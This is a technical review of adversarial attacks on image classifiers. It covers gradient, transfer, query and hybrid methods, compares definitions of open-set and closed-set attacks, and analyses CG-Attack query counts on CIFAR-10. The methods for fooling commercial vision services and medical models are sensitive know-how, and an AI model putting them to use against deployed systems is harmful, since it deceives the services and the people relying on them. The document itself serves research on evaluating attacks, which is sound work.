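# Open-set and closed-set evaluation of adversarial attacks, and tests on commercial vision services

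## Background: adversarial images, surrogate models and prediction services

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to a picture that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, while a person notices little or nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *SoK* and counted 164 attacks on image classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Companies sell access to such classifiers. Testing an attack on one of them is harder than testing it in a laboratory, because the company does not disclose its model's training data and often does not publish the list of answers the model can give.

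### Classifiers, perturbations and goals

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores. A 299 × 299 colour image, the input size of one network common in this literature, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. The classifier turns these into one score for each label in its label set, the list of all the answers it can give, and predicts the label with the highest score. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A network trained on it has 1,000 labels, and its scores normally add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities.

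Write $x$ for the image, $c(x)$ for its correct label and $f(x)$ for the label the classifier predicts. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, an array of small numbers with one entry for each pixel value. An untargeted attack wants any wrong answer and a targeted attack wants a particular one, $\hat{y}$:

$$\text{untargeted: } f(x+\delta) \neq c(x) \qquad \text{targeted: } f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$$

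Untargeted and targeted attacks must both keep the perturbation within a bound, $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$. An untargeted attack on a picture of a dog succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, such as "cat" or "sofa", while a targeted attack must produce the one label the attacker chose, such as "ambulance", and is therefore much harder.

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The laboratory tests in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used a bound of 0.05 on that scale, so each value could move by up to 12 steps out of 255. A bound of 16/255 allows 16 steps, so a red value of 120 may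 end up anywhere between 104 and 136. (A value of 250 can rise by only 5, since the result must still be a valid image.) The bound doesn't limit how much of the picture changes, so all 268,203 values may move at once.

Such a bound is a convenient substitute for "a person would not notice", but it does not measure what people notice. The size of the bound also has a large effect on results. Suya and colleagues observe that almost every attack on an ordinary undefended classifier succeeds nearly 100% of the time with a generous bound, but that halving the bound to 8/255 could push success below 60%. Some attacks instead limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation, or look for the smallest perturbation that works. Their results are not directly comparable with those obtained under a fixed limit per pixel value, which is partly why Ilyas and colleagues declined to compare their attack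 directly with an earlier one.

### A gradient step on a surrogate

With white-box access the attacker has the whole model, including its architecture and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. That is enough to compute a gradient, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the model's error would grow or shrink if that value rose a little. The simplest attack to use it is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

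$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training tries to minimize, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label $\hat{y}$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This lowers the usual training loss for the target label and raises its probability, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains.

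Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such tiny changes could matter. If each value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $n$ = 268,203, $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and an illustrative $m$ of 0.01, each change adds an average of 0.0005 to the score, for a total increase of about 134. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, and on one ImageNet network they changed the predicted label with an $\epsilon$ equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

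Random noise does not add up in this way, because its pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown this difference on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on the scale from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed against specific networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced those networks' accuracy to zero.

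A single FGSM step is crude because the gradient changes as the image changes. Most later attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the result back within the bound. Untargeted attacks customarily use ten steps. Some researchers have used 40 for targeted attacks, though Suya and colleagues call that number arbitrary.

### Three routes to a model the attacker cannot open

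An attacker with black-box access does not have the model's weights. Definitions of the term vary. Ilyas and colleagues use it for an attacker who can submit any image and receive the probabilities of all classes. Suya and colleagues also include an attacker who cannot test anything beforehand and can submit the finished image only once. Under either definition, the attacker cannot evaluate the FGSM formula on the target model, the classifier under attack, because the gradient depends on $\theta$. There are three ways around this.

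A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that the attacker has full access to, and sends the perturbed image to the target. The surrogate may be a network that anyone can download or one that the attacker trained. The method is attractive because it needs only one request per image. It works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes on the same perturbed images, so success depends on how similar the surrogate and target are, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes. Success is not guaranteed, a weakness that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) finds in known black-box attacks generally. Success on the surrogate is also a poor predictor of success on the target. When Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks for longer than usual, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising, in one targeted attack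 from below 20% to nearly 80%.

A query attack needs no surrogate. It sends the target many versions of an image and uses the responses to choose the next version. In principle, an attacker could measure the whole gradient by nudging each pixel value up and down and recording how the score changes. For a 299 × 299 RGB image, that takes 536,406 requests per gradient, so practical attacks either estimate the gradient by changing many values at once or work without gradients, trying random changes and keeping those that help. How well this works depends on how many requests the attacker can make and how much information the target returns in each response.

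Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries to the target. Some use surrogates to choose a good starting image or to suggest which changes to try on the target. Others use the target's answers to retrain the surrogates, or to reweight a group of them, so that later perturbations transfer better. Suya and colleagues added four surrogates to Square Attack, a query attack based on random search. They first sent images computed on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on those that had failed to transfer. Both versions succeeded on every image, but the average number of requests fell from 2,317 to 117. They classify this kind of set-up as one where the surrogates' training data closely match the target's, so there is little reason to expect a twentyfold saving against an unfamiliar model.

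### What a prediction service returns

A prediction service is a model that a company runs on its own computers and rents out by the request. The customer sends an image over the internet, through a programming interface (API), and gets back a list of labels with scores. Google Cloud gives an example in the documentation of its Vision API, with a photograph of a street at night:

| Label | Score |
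|---|---|
| Street | 0.873 |
| Snapshot | 0.852 |
| Town | 0.848 |
| Night | 0.804 |
| Alley | 0.713 |

This output differs from that of a laboratory classifier. The five scores add up to about 4.1, so they cannot be probabilities of mutually exclusive labels, and several of the labels are correct at once. By default the service returns at most ten labels and shows no score for the rest. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked the service, they found no published list of its possible labels. It is not obvious how the formulas above for "wrong answer" and "wanted answer" would apply here.

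Customers pay per request. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* (September 2025 version) lists the first 1,000 label requests each month as free and further requests at 1.50 US dollars per thousand. At that rate, 10,000 requests in one month cost 13.50 dollars. A second kind of analysis of the same picture, such as face detection, counts as another billable unit.

The company does not give customers the model's weights, its training data, or the code that turns its raw output into the list above. Some machine-learning services hide less. Google's Cloud Prediction API, an early target of attacks, let customers train models on their own data. Ilyas and colleagues distinguish it from the Vision API, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. An attacker who uploads the training set knows exactly what the target learned from, so a test on such a service is weak evidence of how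 an attack would perform on a ready-made one, even if the same company runs both.

### Success rate and query count

Two numbers describe the outcome of most tests. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the attack meets the stated success rule within the limits set:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{images on which the attack succeeds}}{\text{images attacked}}$$

The query count is the number of requests the attacker sent for one image. Researchers report its average or median over the images.

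In their main laboratory test, Ilyas and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures at random, gave each a random target class and ran their query attack until the classifier output that class or the attack reached a cap of one million queries. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. They counted an attack as a failure if the classifier's final label was neither correct nor the target, although an untargeted test would count that result as a success.

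The choice of images also affects the measured success rate. The network in that test classified about 78% of unmodified images correctly. An untargeted test that used every image and counted every wrong answer as a success would therefore have a success rate of about 22% even if the attack changed nothing. Most tests avoid this by using only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack.

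### The trouble with a shared dataset

In most laboratory tests of transfer attacks, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same public dataset, usually ImageNet. These tests are easy to repeat because trained ImageNet networks are free to download, and a researcher can use one as the surrogate and another as the target to compute a success rate. But this setup gives the attacker the target's training data and label set, which a customer of a real service has no way to get. Suya and colleagues judge that commercial services are closest to the opposite case, in which the attacker's data does not overlap with the target's. They expect a realistic attacker to have plenty of roughly similar pictures from the internet but no access to the private collection, and they found no attack designed for this situation among the 164.

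The first paper on the subject, by Szegedy and colleagues, suggested how much shared training data helps an attack transfer. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network with the same layers as the first on the second half. Then they computed perturbations for the first network, scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1 and tested them on the other two. The network with different layers but the same training images misclassified 98% of the perturbed images. The network with identical layers but different training images misclassified 43%, and random noise of equal strength caused errors on about 3%. The attack still worked on the network trained on different images, but its success rate was less than half as high, even though both halves came from one collection and had the same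 ten labels. A downloaded ImageNet network and a commercial service have less in common, because their photographs come from different collections and their lists of labels may differ. A success rate measured on a shared dataset therefore includes any benefit from the sharing, and the size of that benefit can't be determined from the success rate alone.

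## Stating what the attacker knows: closed set, open set and the degrees between

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can do and knows. In work on transfer attacks, it usually covers access to the target model but not training data. For example, the threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers parameters, gradients and queries, but does not specify whether the surrogate and the target were trained on the same photographs or have the same labels. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) checked 18 published techniques and found overlapping training data in nearly all the tests. One exception was the split-MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, though its networks still had the same labels.

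Papers that do describe the attacker's data often use the terms "closed-set" and "open-set". The definitions differ, even between two papers that share three authors.

### Competing definitions of an open-set attack

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, call an attack closed-set if the attacker knows the target's training dataset and open-set otherwise. The definition does not depend on the target's architecture.

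They then build two laboratory versions of the open-set attack. In the first, the surrogate and the target learn the same classes, but each trains on a different half of each class's images. This simulates an attacker who has the list of class labels and collects pictures of each class from the internet. In the second, the surrogate and the target have no classes in common. This simulates an attack on a service that has not released its full list of labels, and Feng and colleagues call it an extreme setting.

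Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, define the terms more narrowly. They call an attack closed-set if the surrogate and target models have the same training images and the same categories, and open-set if the models have no training images or output categories in common. Their main open-set test uses surrogates trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, against targets trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. An attack that uses the target's classes but different photographs fits neither definition.

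In a third reading, "open-set" means that the attacker does not know the label set. This reading comes easily to anyone who has seen the phrase in other parts of computer vision. Under it, an attacker who has the target's list of labels but none of its training images would not count as open-set.

Several claims depend on which definition of open-set is used. The split-MNIST experiment of 2013 was an open-set test as Feng and colleagues define it, so no later work could claim to be the first. It doesn't count under Yin and colleagues' definition, because both parts of the split contained the same digit classes.

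The difference matters most for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants the answer "ambulance" and has a surrogate with an "ambulance" class can aim at that class directly, even if the surrogate learned it from different photographs. If the surrogate has no such class, the attacker cannot do this. If the target's label list is also hidden, the attacker does not know whether "ambulance" is a possible answer. The claim that targeted attacks succeed in the open-set setting can therefore be modest or surprising, depending on which condition the paper means. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?* (2021) avoids the ambiguity by specifying disjoint label spaces, the harder condition.

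Whether a test on a commercial service counts as open-set also depends on the definition. Yin and colleagues attacked Imagga, a service that tags photographs, using a surrogate trained on ImageNet. They describe Imagga's model as trained on an unknown dataset of more than 3,000 types of everyday objects. The attack is open-set under the broad definition but probably not under their own, because those 3,000 types and the 1,000 ImageNet classes very likely overlap, and they report the test under a separate heading.

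The broad definition depends on what the attacker knows, whereas a laboratory test controls what training data the models share. An attacker might download a surrogate trained on ImageNet without knowing that the target was also trained on ImageNet. That attack is open-set under the broad definition, even though the training data overlap completely. An experimenter can rule out overlap in a laboratory, but nobody outside the company can do so for a commercial service.

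Other papers use different names for related conditions. According to Feng and colleagues, some researchers call the open-set attack "data-free". *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) uses "cross-domain" for attacks whose surrogates and target were trained on different datasets, and "no-box" for an attacker who has neither a large training set nor a model pretrained on one. Jalwana and colleagues call an attack "pure black-box" only if the attacker also doesn't know how many classes the target has. They let the attacker assume only that the target can correctly label the image under attack. Someone comparing results from two papers has to check the datasets and label lists, because the names don't show whether the conditions match.

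From here on, "open-set" has the broad meaning of an attack on a target whose training data the attacker does not know. We add "same classes" or "other classes" where the distinction matters.

### Open-set recognition and face identification

In open-set recognition, "open set" describes the task of a single classifier. An ordinary classifier must choose one of its labels for every picture. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained only on animals that receives a picture of an aeroplane and wrongly puts it in one of the animal classes. An open-set recognition system should report that the picture belongs to none of its known classes.

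One method, OpenMax, does this by adding an extra class for everything unknown. For each of the $c$ known classes it takes the classifier's raw score $l_i$ and a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which is smaller the further the picture lies from typical training pictures of that class. It then moves part of every score to the extra class:

$$\hat{l}_i = w_i\, l_i \;\; (i \leq c) \qquad \hat{l}_{c+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{c} (1-w_i)\, l_i$$

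Suppose the aeroplane gets raw scores of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and both weights are 0.3. The new scores are 1.8 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 5.6 for "unknown", so the system rejects the picture.

An attacker can target this rejection step too. In an experiment with six known classes from CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy on the known classes from about 93% to 9%. The score for telling known from unknown pictures fell from about 84 to 46, where guessing gives 50. Such an attack need not be open-set in the sense of the previous section, since many of their tests are white-box, which means the attacker has the whole model.

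Open-set face identification is a similar task. A camera at an office door might compare each visitor with photographs of the staff. If every visitor is on the staff list, the system only has to find the closest match, and the task is closed-set identification. If strangers may also turn up, the system must be able to answer "nobody on the list", and the task is open-set. An attacker who wants a stranger to pass as an employee may have a surrogate trained on the same faces as the target, or on quite different ones. The door system is open-set in both cases, but whether the attack is open-set depends only on the surrogate's training data.

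### The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues

Suya and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge along four axes instead of using two terms. They built the scheme for their survey of 164 attacks, which covers work from 2014 to 2023 and includes 102 papers from major security and machine-learning conferences.

Their first axis is interaction, meaning whether the attacker can query the target and use the answers before sending the final image. A malware writer may have no access to the victim's detection system beforehand. At the other extreme, an attacker may have an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware and query it without limit.

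For attackers who can query the model, the survey distinguishes label-only, top-k and full-score feedback. Even when k is 1, top-k feedback gives the attacker more information than label-only feedback, because it includes the confidence score for the predicted label.

The quality of the attacker's data depends on how much it overlaps with the target's, in image content or in labels. The overlap can be absent, partial or complete. If both datasets contain pictures of dogs, their content overlaps even if one labels them "dog" and the other labels them by breed. Suya and colleagues place real services closest to no overlap. They think partial overlap best fits a target whose private data includes some public datasets.

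The taxonomy defines overlap by the distributions, the larger populations of pictures from which the datasets come, and not by the individual files. It therefore classifies the same-classes test of Feng and colleagues differently than they do. The two halves of CIFAR-10 have no image in common, so the test is open-set by their definition. But the halves come from one distribution, so the taxonomy counts the test as complete overlap, along with ordinary closed-set tests. The taxonomy seems the better guide here, because both halves went through the same collection, selection and labelling, an advantage that an attacker who gathers photographs independently would not have.

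The last axis is how much data the attacker starts with. The data is "sufficient" if the attacker can train useful models on it. The survey sets no fixed threshold, but suggests that the data could count as sufficient if a surrogate trained on it has an accuracy within some stated percentage of the target's.

Pretrained models complicate the scheme, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from a dataset without having it. Suya and colleagues treat them as a sub-axis. If the attack uses only the downloaded model, they set the quantity of data to zero and judge data quality by the model's training data. A standard laboratory test with two ImageNet networks thus counts as an attack with complete overlap and insufficient data. They put query attacks that use no data under "no overlap", which they describe as a matter of convenience.

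### What partial overlap does to a transfer attack

*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the success of untargeted attacks rises steadily from no overlap to complete overlap, as one might expect. One of its motivating cases is a hospital that uses a model to judge pain from facial expressions. A patient who wants drugs has a reason to fool the model but can't query it. The patient could collect photographs of faces and train a surrogate on them, but would have to guess the labels, because there are many medical definitions and scales of pain.

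They varied shared classes and shared images separately. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its images, so they could change the overlap without changing the number of classes or the amount of training data. With 100% of the data shared, both models learned from the same half, and with 0% they learned from different halves. The two models always had the same architecture, which favours the attacker. For each combination, they attacked the surrogate with up to 1,000 gradient steps and measured how much the target's accuracy fell on test images from the shared classes, averaged over five runs.

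These are the correlations they found between the overlap and the success of the attack:

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

A positive number means that more overlap went with more success. On CIFAR-10 the attacks did better when the models shared fewer images, and on CIFAR-100 when they shared fewer classes. Success also peaked at some intermediate levels of overlap. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, sharing half the classes and three quarters of the images gave a success rate of 35%, higher than every neighbouring combination. Richards and colleagues have no theory that explains this.

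I would not read too much into the individual signs.

When few classes are shared, each run uses test images from only those classes, which the experimenters drew at random. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results varied more between runs as the number of shared classes fell. Still, a test designer cannot infer an attack's success at partial overlap from measurements at complete overlap and no overlap.

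Richards and colleagues also propose a "masked" attack that gives a more dependable estimate. For each step, it blanks out a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs, computes the gradient, and averages the results over 100 such selections, so the perturbation cannot rely on any one class that the target might lack. This requires 100 gradient calculations per step. The attack's success hardly depended on shared classes but rose with shared images. An attacker or defender can therefore run it with few shared classes and no shared images and treat the result as a lower bound.

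### Combinations that the survey found empty

Three levels of overlap, two of quantity and four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of three kinds of feedback) make 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them:

| Attacker's data | No queries | Label-only | Top-k | Full-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, insufficient | studied | studied | one attack | studied |
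| No overlap, sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial overlap, insufficient | studied | empty | empty | studied |
| Partial overlap, sufficient | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete overlap, insufficient | studied | studied | empty | studied |
| Complete overlap, sufficient | studied | studied | empty | studied |

In eight of the empty combinations, the attacker has plenty of data, but it overlaps little or not at all with the target's. The top-k column contains only one attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, although a deployed service is most likely to return top-k feedback. Clarifai, another company that sells image recognition, returned scores for at most 200 classes. The survey's own attempt at a better top-k attack left much room for improvement.

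Some cells are empty because of how the survey classifies attacks. In the work of Richards and colleagues, the attacker builds a dataset and trains a surrogate on it, which sounds like sufficient data with partial overlap. The survey nevertheless puts the masked attack among those that need only a pretrained surrogate and no data. It also lists the method from *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) under full-score feedback with complete overlap, but the paper includes a label-only experiment as well, with five surrogates trained on 100 ImageNet classes that did not occur in its main test. These surrogates helped Boundary Attack, a label-only query attack, find smaller perturbations than it found with random sampling, though surrogates trained on the full dataset helped more. That experiment belongs in one of the label-only cells marked as empty, and the correct cell depends on whether the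 target was also trained on those 100 classes.

Work by Jalwana and colleagues, published after the survey, fits the neglected rows better. They downloaded about two million photographs from sources such as Flickr and Google Search, using the ImageNet class names as search terms. They used part of this collection to train surrogates with 2, 14 or 25 classes, with about 1,000 images per class, and then attacked ordinary ImageNet networks. Ten of the 25 labels did not occur in the targets. They also used the photographs to train a generator, a network that produces perturbations. In the taxonomy, this is a transfer attack with sufficient data and partial overlap. The researchers say there is no overlap, but they are comparing the datasets rather than the distributions.

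They also extended the attack to label-only queries. They used the target to label blended pictures that lie close to the border between two classes, then trained the surrogates on those labels. This improved on the transfer attack by 5.1%, with 10,000 training samples per class. At least two of the cells that were empty in 2023 therefore now have a candidate attack, but neither experiment tested a commercial service. The top-k cells remain as they were in the 2023 survey, since neither attack uses top-k scores.

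### Four attackers and what their successes would prove

Suppose that four attackers each succeed on 90 out of 100 images. The definitions place them as follows:

| Attacker | Feng and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Suya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet surrogate, ImageNet target | closed-set | closed-set | complete overlap, pretrained surrogate |
| Surrogate trained on self-collected photographs of the target's classes | open-set, same classes | neither | partial or complete overlap, sufficient data |
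| ImageNet surrogate, commercial tagging service | open-set | uncertain, probably neither | uncertain, probably partial overlap, pretrained surrogate |
| No surrogate, queries only | makes no difference | makes no difference | no overlap, by convention |

When the surrogate and the target are both trained on ImageNet, a successful attack shows that the perturbations survive a change of architecture or a new training run. This result is useful to a company whose model was trained on a known public dataset, because attackers can get the same data. It is weak evidence about a model trained on private data.

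An attack that succeeds with self-collected photographs shows more than one that relies on the target's training images, because it works without those images, provided that the attacker knows the classes. How much more it shows depends on the source of the photographs. Collecting them from the internet is a harder test than splitting one dataset, so a report should state which was done. The result does not carry over to a service that does not disclose its label list. Richards and colleagues note that Clarifai gave only a minimum number of classes for many of its models, with no complete list.

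Success against the tagging service is the most direct evidence that someone could fool that service, at least on the day of the test and by the test's definition of success. It does not prove that the attack works without shared data, because the company may also have used ImageNet. If the attacker also sent queries, the result does not separate the surrogate's contribution from that of the service's answers. A comparison run can separate them. On Imagga, Yin and colleagues ran six attacks with and without the perturbation generator they had trained on a surrogate.

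When an attack without a surrogate succeeds, it shows that the target's answers reveal enough, within the query budget, to find a working perturbation. Such an attack does not use training data, so the attacker loses nothing when a test changes from closed-set to open-set, but the measured results may still change. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Feng and colleagues, NES, the query attack of Ilyas and colleagues, needed an average of 169 queries for a successful untargeted attack on one architecture in the closed-set test, 225 in the open-set test with the same classes, and 251 in the open-set test with other classes. NES used no surrogate in any of these tests, so the increase must come from the targets, which had learned from different data, or from chance. Any open-set test of a hybrid attack should therefore include a pure query attack on the same targets, to show how much of the change is unrelated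 to the surrogate.

A pure query attack still requires some knowledge of the target's label set. For a targeted attack, the attacker must choose a label that the target can return. For an untargeted attack, the attacker must know which answers count as correct, since a service might label a German shepherd "dog", "mammal" or "pet". An attacker without the list can collect labels by sending ordinary photographs, but sees only the labels returned for those photographs.

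## Testing untargeted attacks when surrogate and target share no training data

A researcher who trains both the surrogates and the target can train them on different images, then attack the target as if its training data were secret. Repeating the attack with surrogates that share the target's training data gives the closed-set result for comparison.

### Separating the training data

The simplest method is to split one dataset. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each. For an open-set test in which the surrogates and target share the same classes, the surrogates learn each class from 2,500 pictures and the target learns it from the other 2,500. For a test with different classes, the surrogates learn five classes and the target learns the other five, using all 5,000 pictures per class.

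A researcher can also use two datasets, such as CIFAR-10 for the surrogates and CIFAR-100 for the target, but their pictures may still share a source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, so they are a weaker test of unfamiliar data than one might expect from their names. Classes can also overlap in meaning, which is why Liu, Zhou and colleagues left out ten CIFAR-100 classes in *DifAttack*.

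The closed-set and open-set runs should use the same perturbation bound, query budget and success rule, and the same test images where possible. Keeping the images the same is harder when the surrogate and target are trained on different classes, because a target trained on only five of ten classes can't correctly label images of the other five. In that case, the closed-set run should use only images from the target's five classes.

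Architecture matters too. Feng and colleagues trained four architectures and attacked each in turn, using the other three as surrogates, so the attacker never had a surrogate with the target's architecture, even in the closed-set test.

### How CG-Attack transfers part of what it learns

Feng and colleagues designed CG-Attack, a hybrid attack, for targets that differ from the surrogates in architecture, training images and classes. It learns an image-dependent probability distribution that gives high probability to perturbations that fool a classifier. Most attacks on a surrogate compute a single perturbation for each image.

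To define this distribution, write $s_j$ for the classifier's score for class $j$ and $y$ for the correct class. The loss $L$ is the lead that the correct class still has over its closest rival, or zero if it has lost the lead:

$$L(\delta) = \max\left(0,\; s_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x+\delta)\right) \qquad P(\delta \mid x) \propto e^{-\lambda L(\delta)}$$

Perturbations outside the bound get probability zero. A perturbation inside the bound that fools the classifier has a loss of 0 and a weight of 1. If the constant $\lambda$ were 1, one that left the correct class 2 points ahead would have a weight of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

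CG-Attack represents the distribution with a conditional flow model, a network that turns simple random numbers into perturbations through a series of reversible steps:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot z_0, \quad z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) \qquad \delta = g_\phi(z; x)$$

Here $z_0$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The values $\mu$ and $\sigma$ shift and stretch them, and the network $g$, with weights $\phi$, turns the result into a perturbation for the image $x$. Because the steps are reversible, the attacker can compute the probability that the model gives to any perturbation.

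To train the model, the attacker draws many random perturbations within the bound, adds them to pictures, and records the surrogates' losses. Training then fits the model's distribution to the one these losses define. The attacker does not need to run a white-box attack on every training picture.

When attacking a new picture, the attacker keeps $\phi$ fixed and relearns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the target's answers:

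1. Start with the $\mu$ learned from the surrogates and a $\sigma$ of 1.
2. Draw a batch of $z$ values, turn them into perturbations and send the perturbed pictures to the target.
3. Stop if one of them fools the target. Otherwise, move $\mu$ and $\sigma$ towards the $z$ values with the lowest losses and draw another batch.

The network maps each $z$ to a perturbation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ determine which $z$ values the attacker tries. If the target makes the same mistakes as the surrogates, the starting values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ may work immediately. Otherwise, the attacker can adjust them without retraining the network, which has too many weights to learn from a few hundred of the target's answers. Adjusting them only helps if the mapping is useful for the new target. Feng and colleagues assume that two separately trained classifiers would give nearly the same $\phi$.

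The method should depend less on class names than an attack that follows a surrogate's gradient, because the network receives only a picture and random numbers, and the loss during the attack comes from the target's own scores. The attacker can therefore perturb a picture of a truck even if no surrogate has a "truck" class. An attacker who uses a surrogate's gradient must choose one of the surrogate's classes to compute it. Liu and colleagues left four gradient-based hybrid attacks out of their open-set test because the surrogates lacked the classes of the test pictures. A workaround must exist, since Feng and colleagues report results for two of the four, P-RGF and Subspace, with surrogates that had none of the target's classes.

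CG-Attack still depends on the surrogates' training images. Its network is trained only on images the attacker owns, and the design does not guarantee good perturbations for very different images.

### CG-Attack on the two halves of CIFAR-10

Feng and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with full-score feedback, a bound of 0.03125 (about 8 steps out of 255) and a budget of 10,000 queries per picture. They compared CG-Attack with ten other attacks. Three of these are useful here. TREMBA is another hybrid, which uses surrogates to learn a small space of perturbations to search. NES and SignHunter are query attacks without surrogates. NES estimates the gradient, and SignHunter estimates only the sign of each entry. With a ResNet as the target, the successful attacks took this many queries on average:

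| Attack | Surrogates | Closed set | Open set, same classes | Open set, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | yes | 82 | 123 | 104 |
| TREMBA | yes | 121 | 247 | 189 |
| NES | no | 169 | 225 | 251 |
| SignHunter | no | 135 | 141 | 138 |

Success rates hardly changed. CG-Attack succeeded on 100% of pictures in the closed-set and same-classes tests, and on 98.8% in the other-classes test. TREMBA stayed between 90% and 92%. But the budget of 10,000 queries is so far above the average number used that an attack could need several times as many queries and still succeed on almost every picture. Query counts, or success rates within a much smaller budget, are more informative in a test like this.

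Feng and colleagues conclude that surrogates do not help CG-Attack significantly less when their training images and class labels differ from the target's. They report that its success rate fell by 0.53%, the smallest fall among the hybrids. Averaged over all four targets, the falls in their table are somewhat larger, at 0.65 points with the same classes and 1.3 points with different classes. Subspace's success rate even rose in the same-classes test, from 92.5% to 94.0%.

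### Query-only attacks as a control

NES uses no surrogates, so they cannot explain the rise in its query count, but the split also changes the target. Splitting CIFAR-10 halves the target's training data, and splitting it by class also reduces the target from ten classes to five. Either change could make the target easier or harder to fool, regardless of what the attacker knows. An increase in a hybrid attack's queries is therefore weak evidence about its surrogates unless it is compared with the change for query-only attacks on the same targets.

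On the ResNet, the result of this comparison depends on the control. CG-Attack's query count rose by about half with the same classes and a quarter with other classes. SignHunter's stayed almost constant, so CG-Attack lost ground to it in both tests. NES's rose by a third and a half, so CG-Attack lost ground to it with the same classes but gained some with other classes. The ResNet was also the target on which CG-Attack's query count rose least. The averages over all four targets give a clearer picture:

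| Attack | Surrogates | Closed set | Open set, same classes | Open set, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | yes | 53 | 100 | 121 |
| TREMBA | yes | 114 | 184 | 190 |
| NES | no | 272 | 208 | 319 |
| SignHunter | no | 189 | 162 | 149 |

CG-Attack lost part of its advantage over both SignHunter and NES when the surrogate and target shared no training data, though the size of the loss depended on the control. Its average query count roughly doubled, while SignHunter's fell. In the closed-set test, CG-Attack needed 72% fewer queries than SignHunter. Without shared training data, it needed 38% fewer with the same classes and 19% fewer with different classes. Compared with NES, the reduction shrank from 81% to 52% with the same classes and 62% with different classes.

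The medians lead to the same conclusion. In the closed-set test, CG-Attack's median was one query for every target, so at least half of the successful attacks succeeded with the first perturbation, which depends only on what the attacker learned from the surrogates. With other classes, the median was 21 for every target. CG-Attack's medians in this experiment are always 1, 21 or 41, which suggests that it sends one picture first and then batches of 20. The first perturbation thus failed more often than not, and the attack then needed the target's answers to succeed.

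The averages above also leave out failures. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, CG-Attack would average about 254 queries in the other-classes test and SignHunter about 204, so CG-Attack would lose its advantage. In the closed-set test, CG-Attack would still be far ahead, averaging about 55 queries compared with about 419 for SignHunter.

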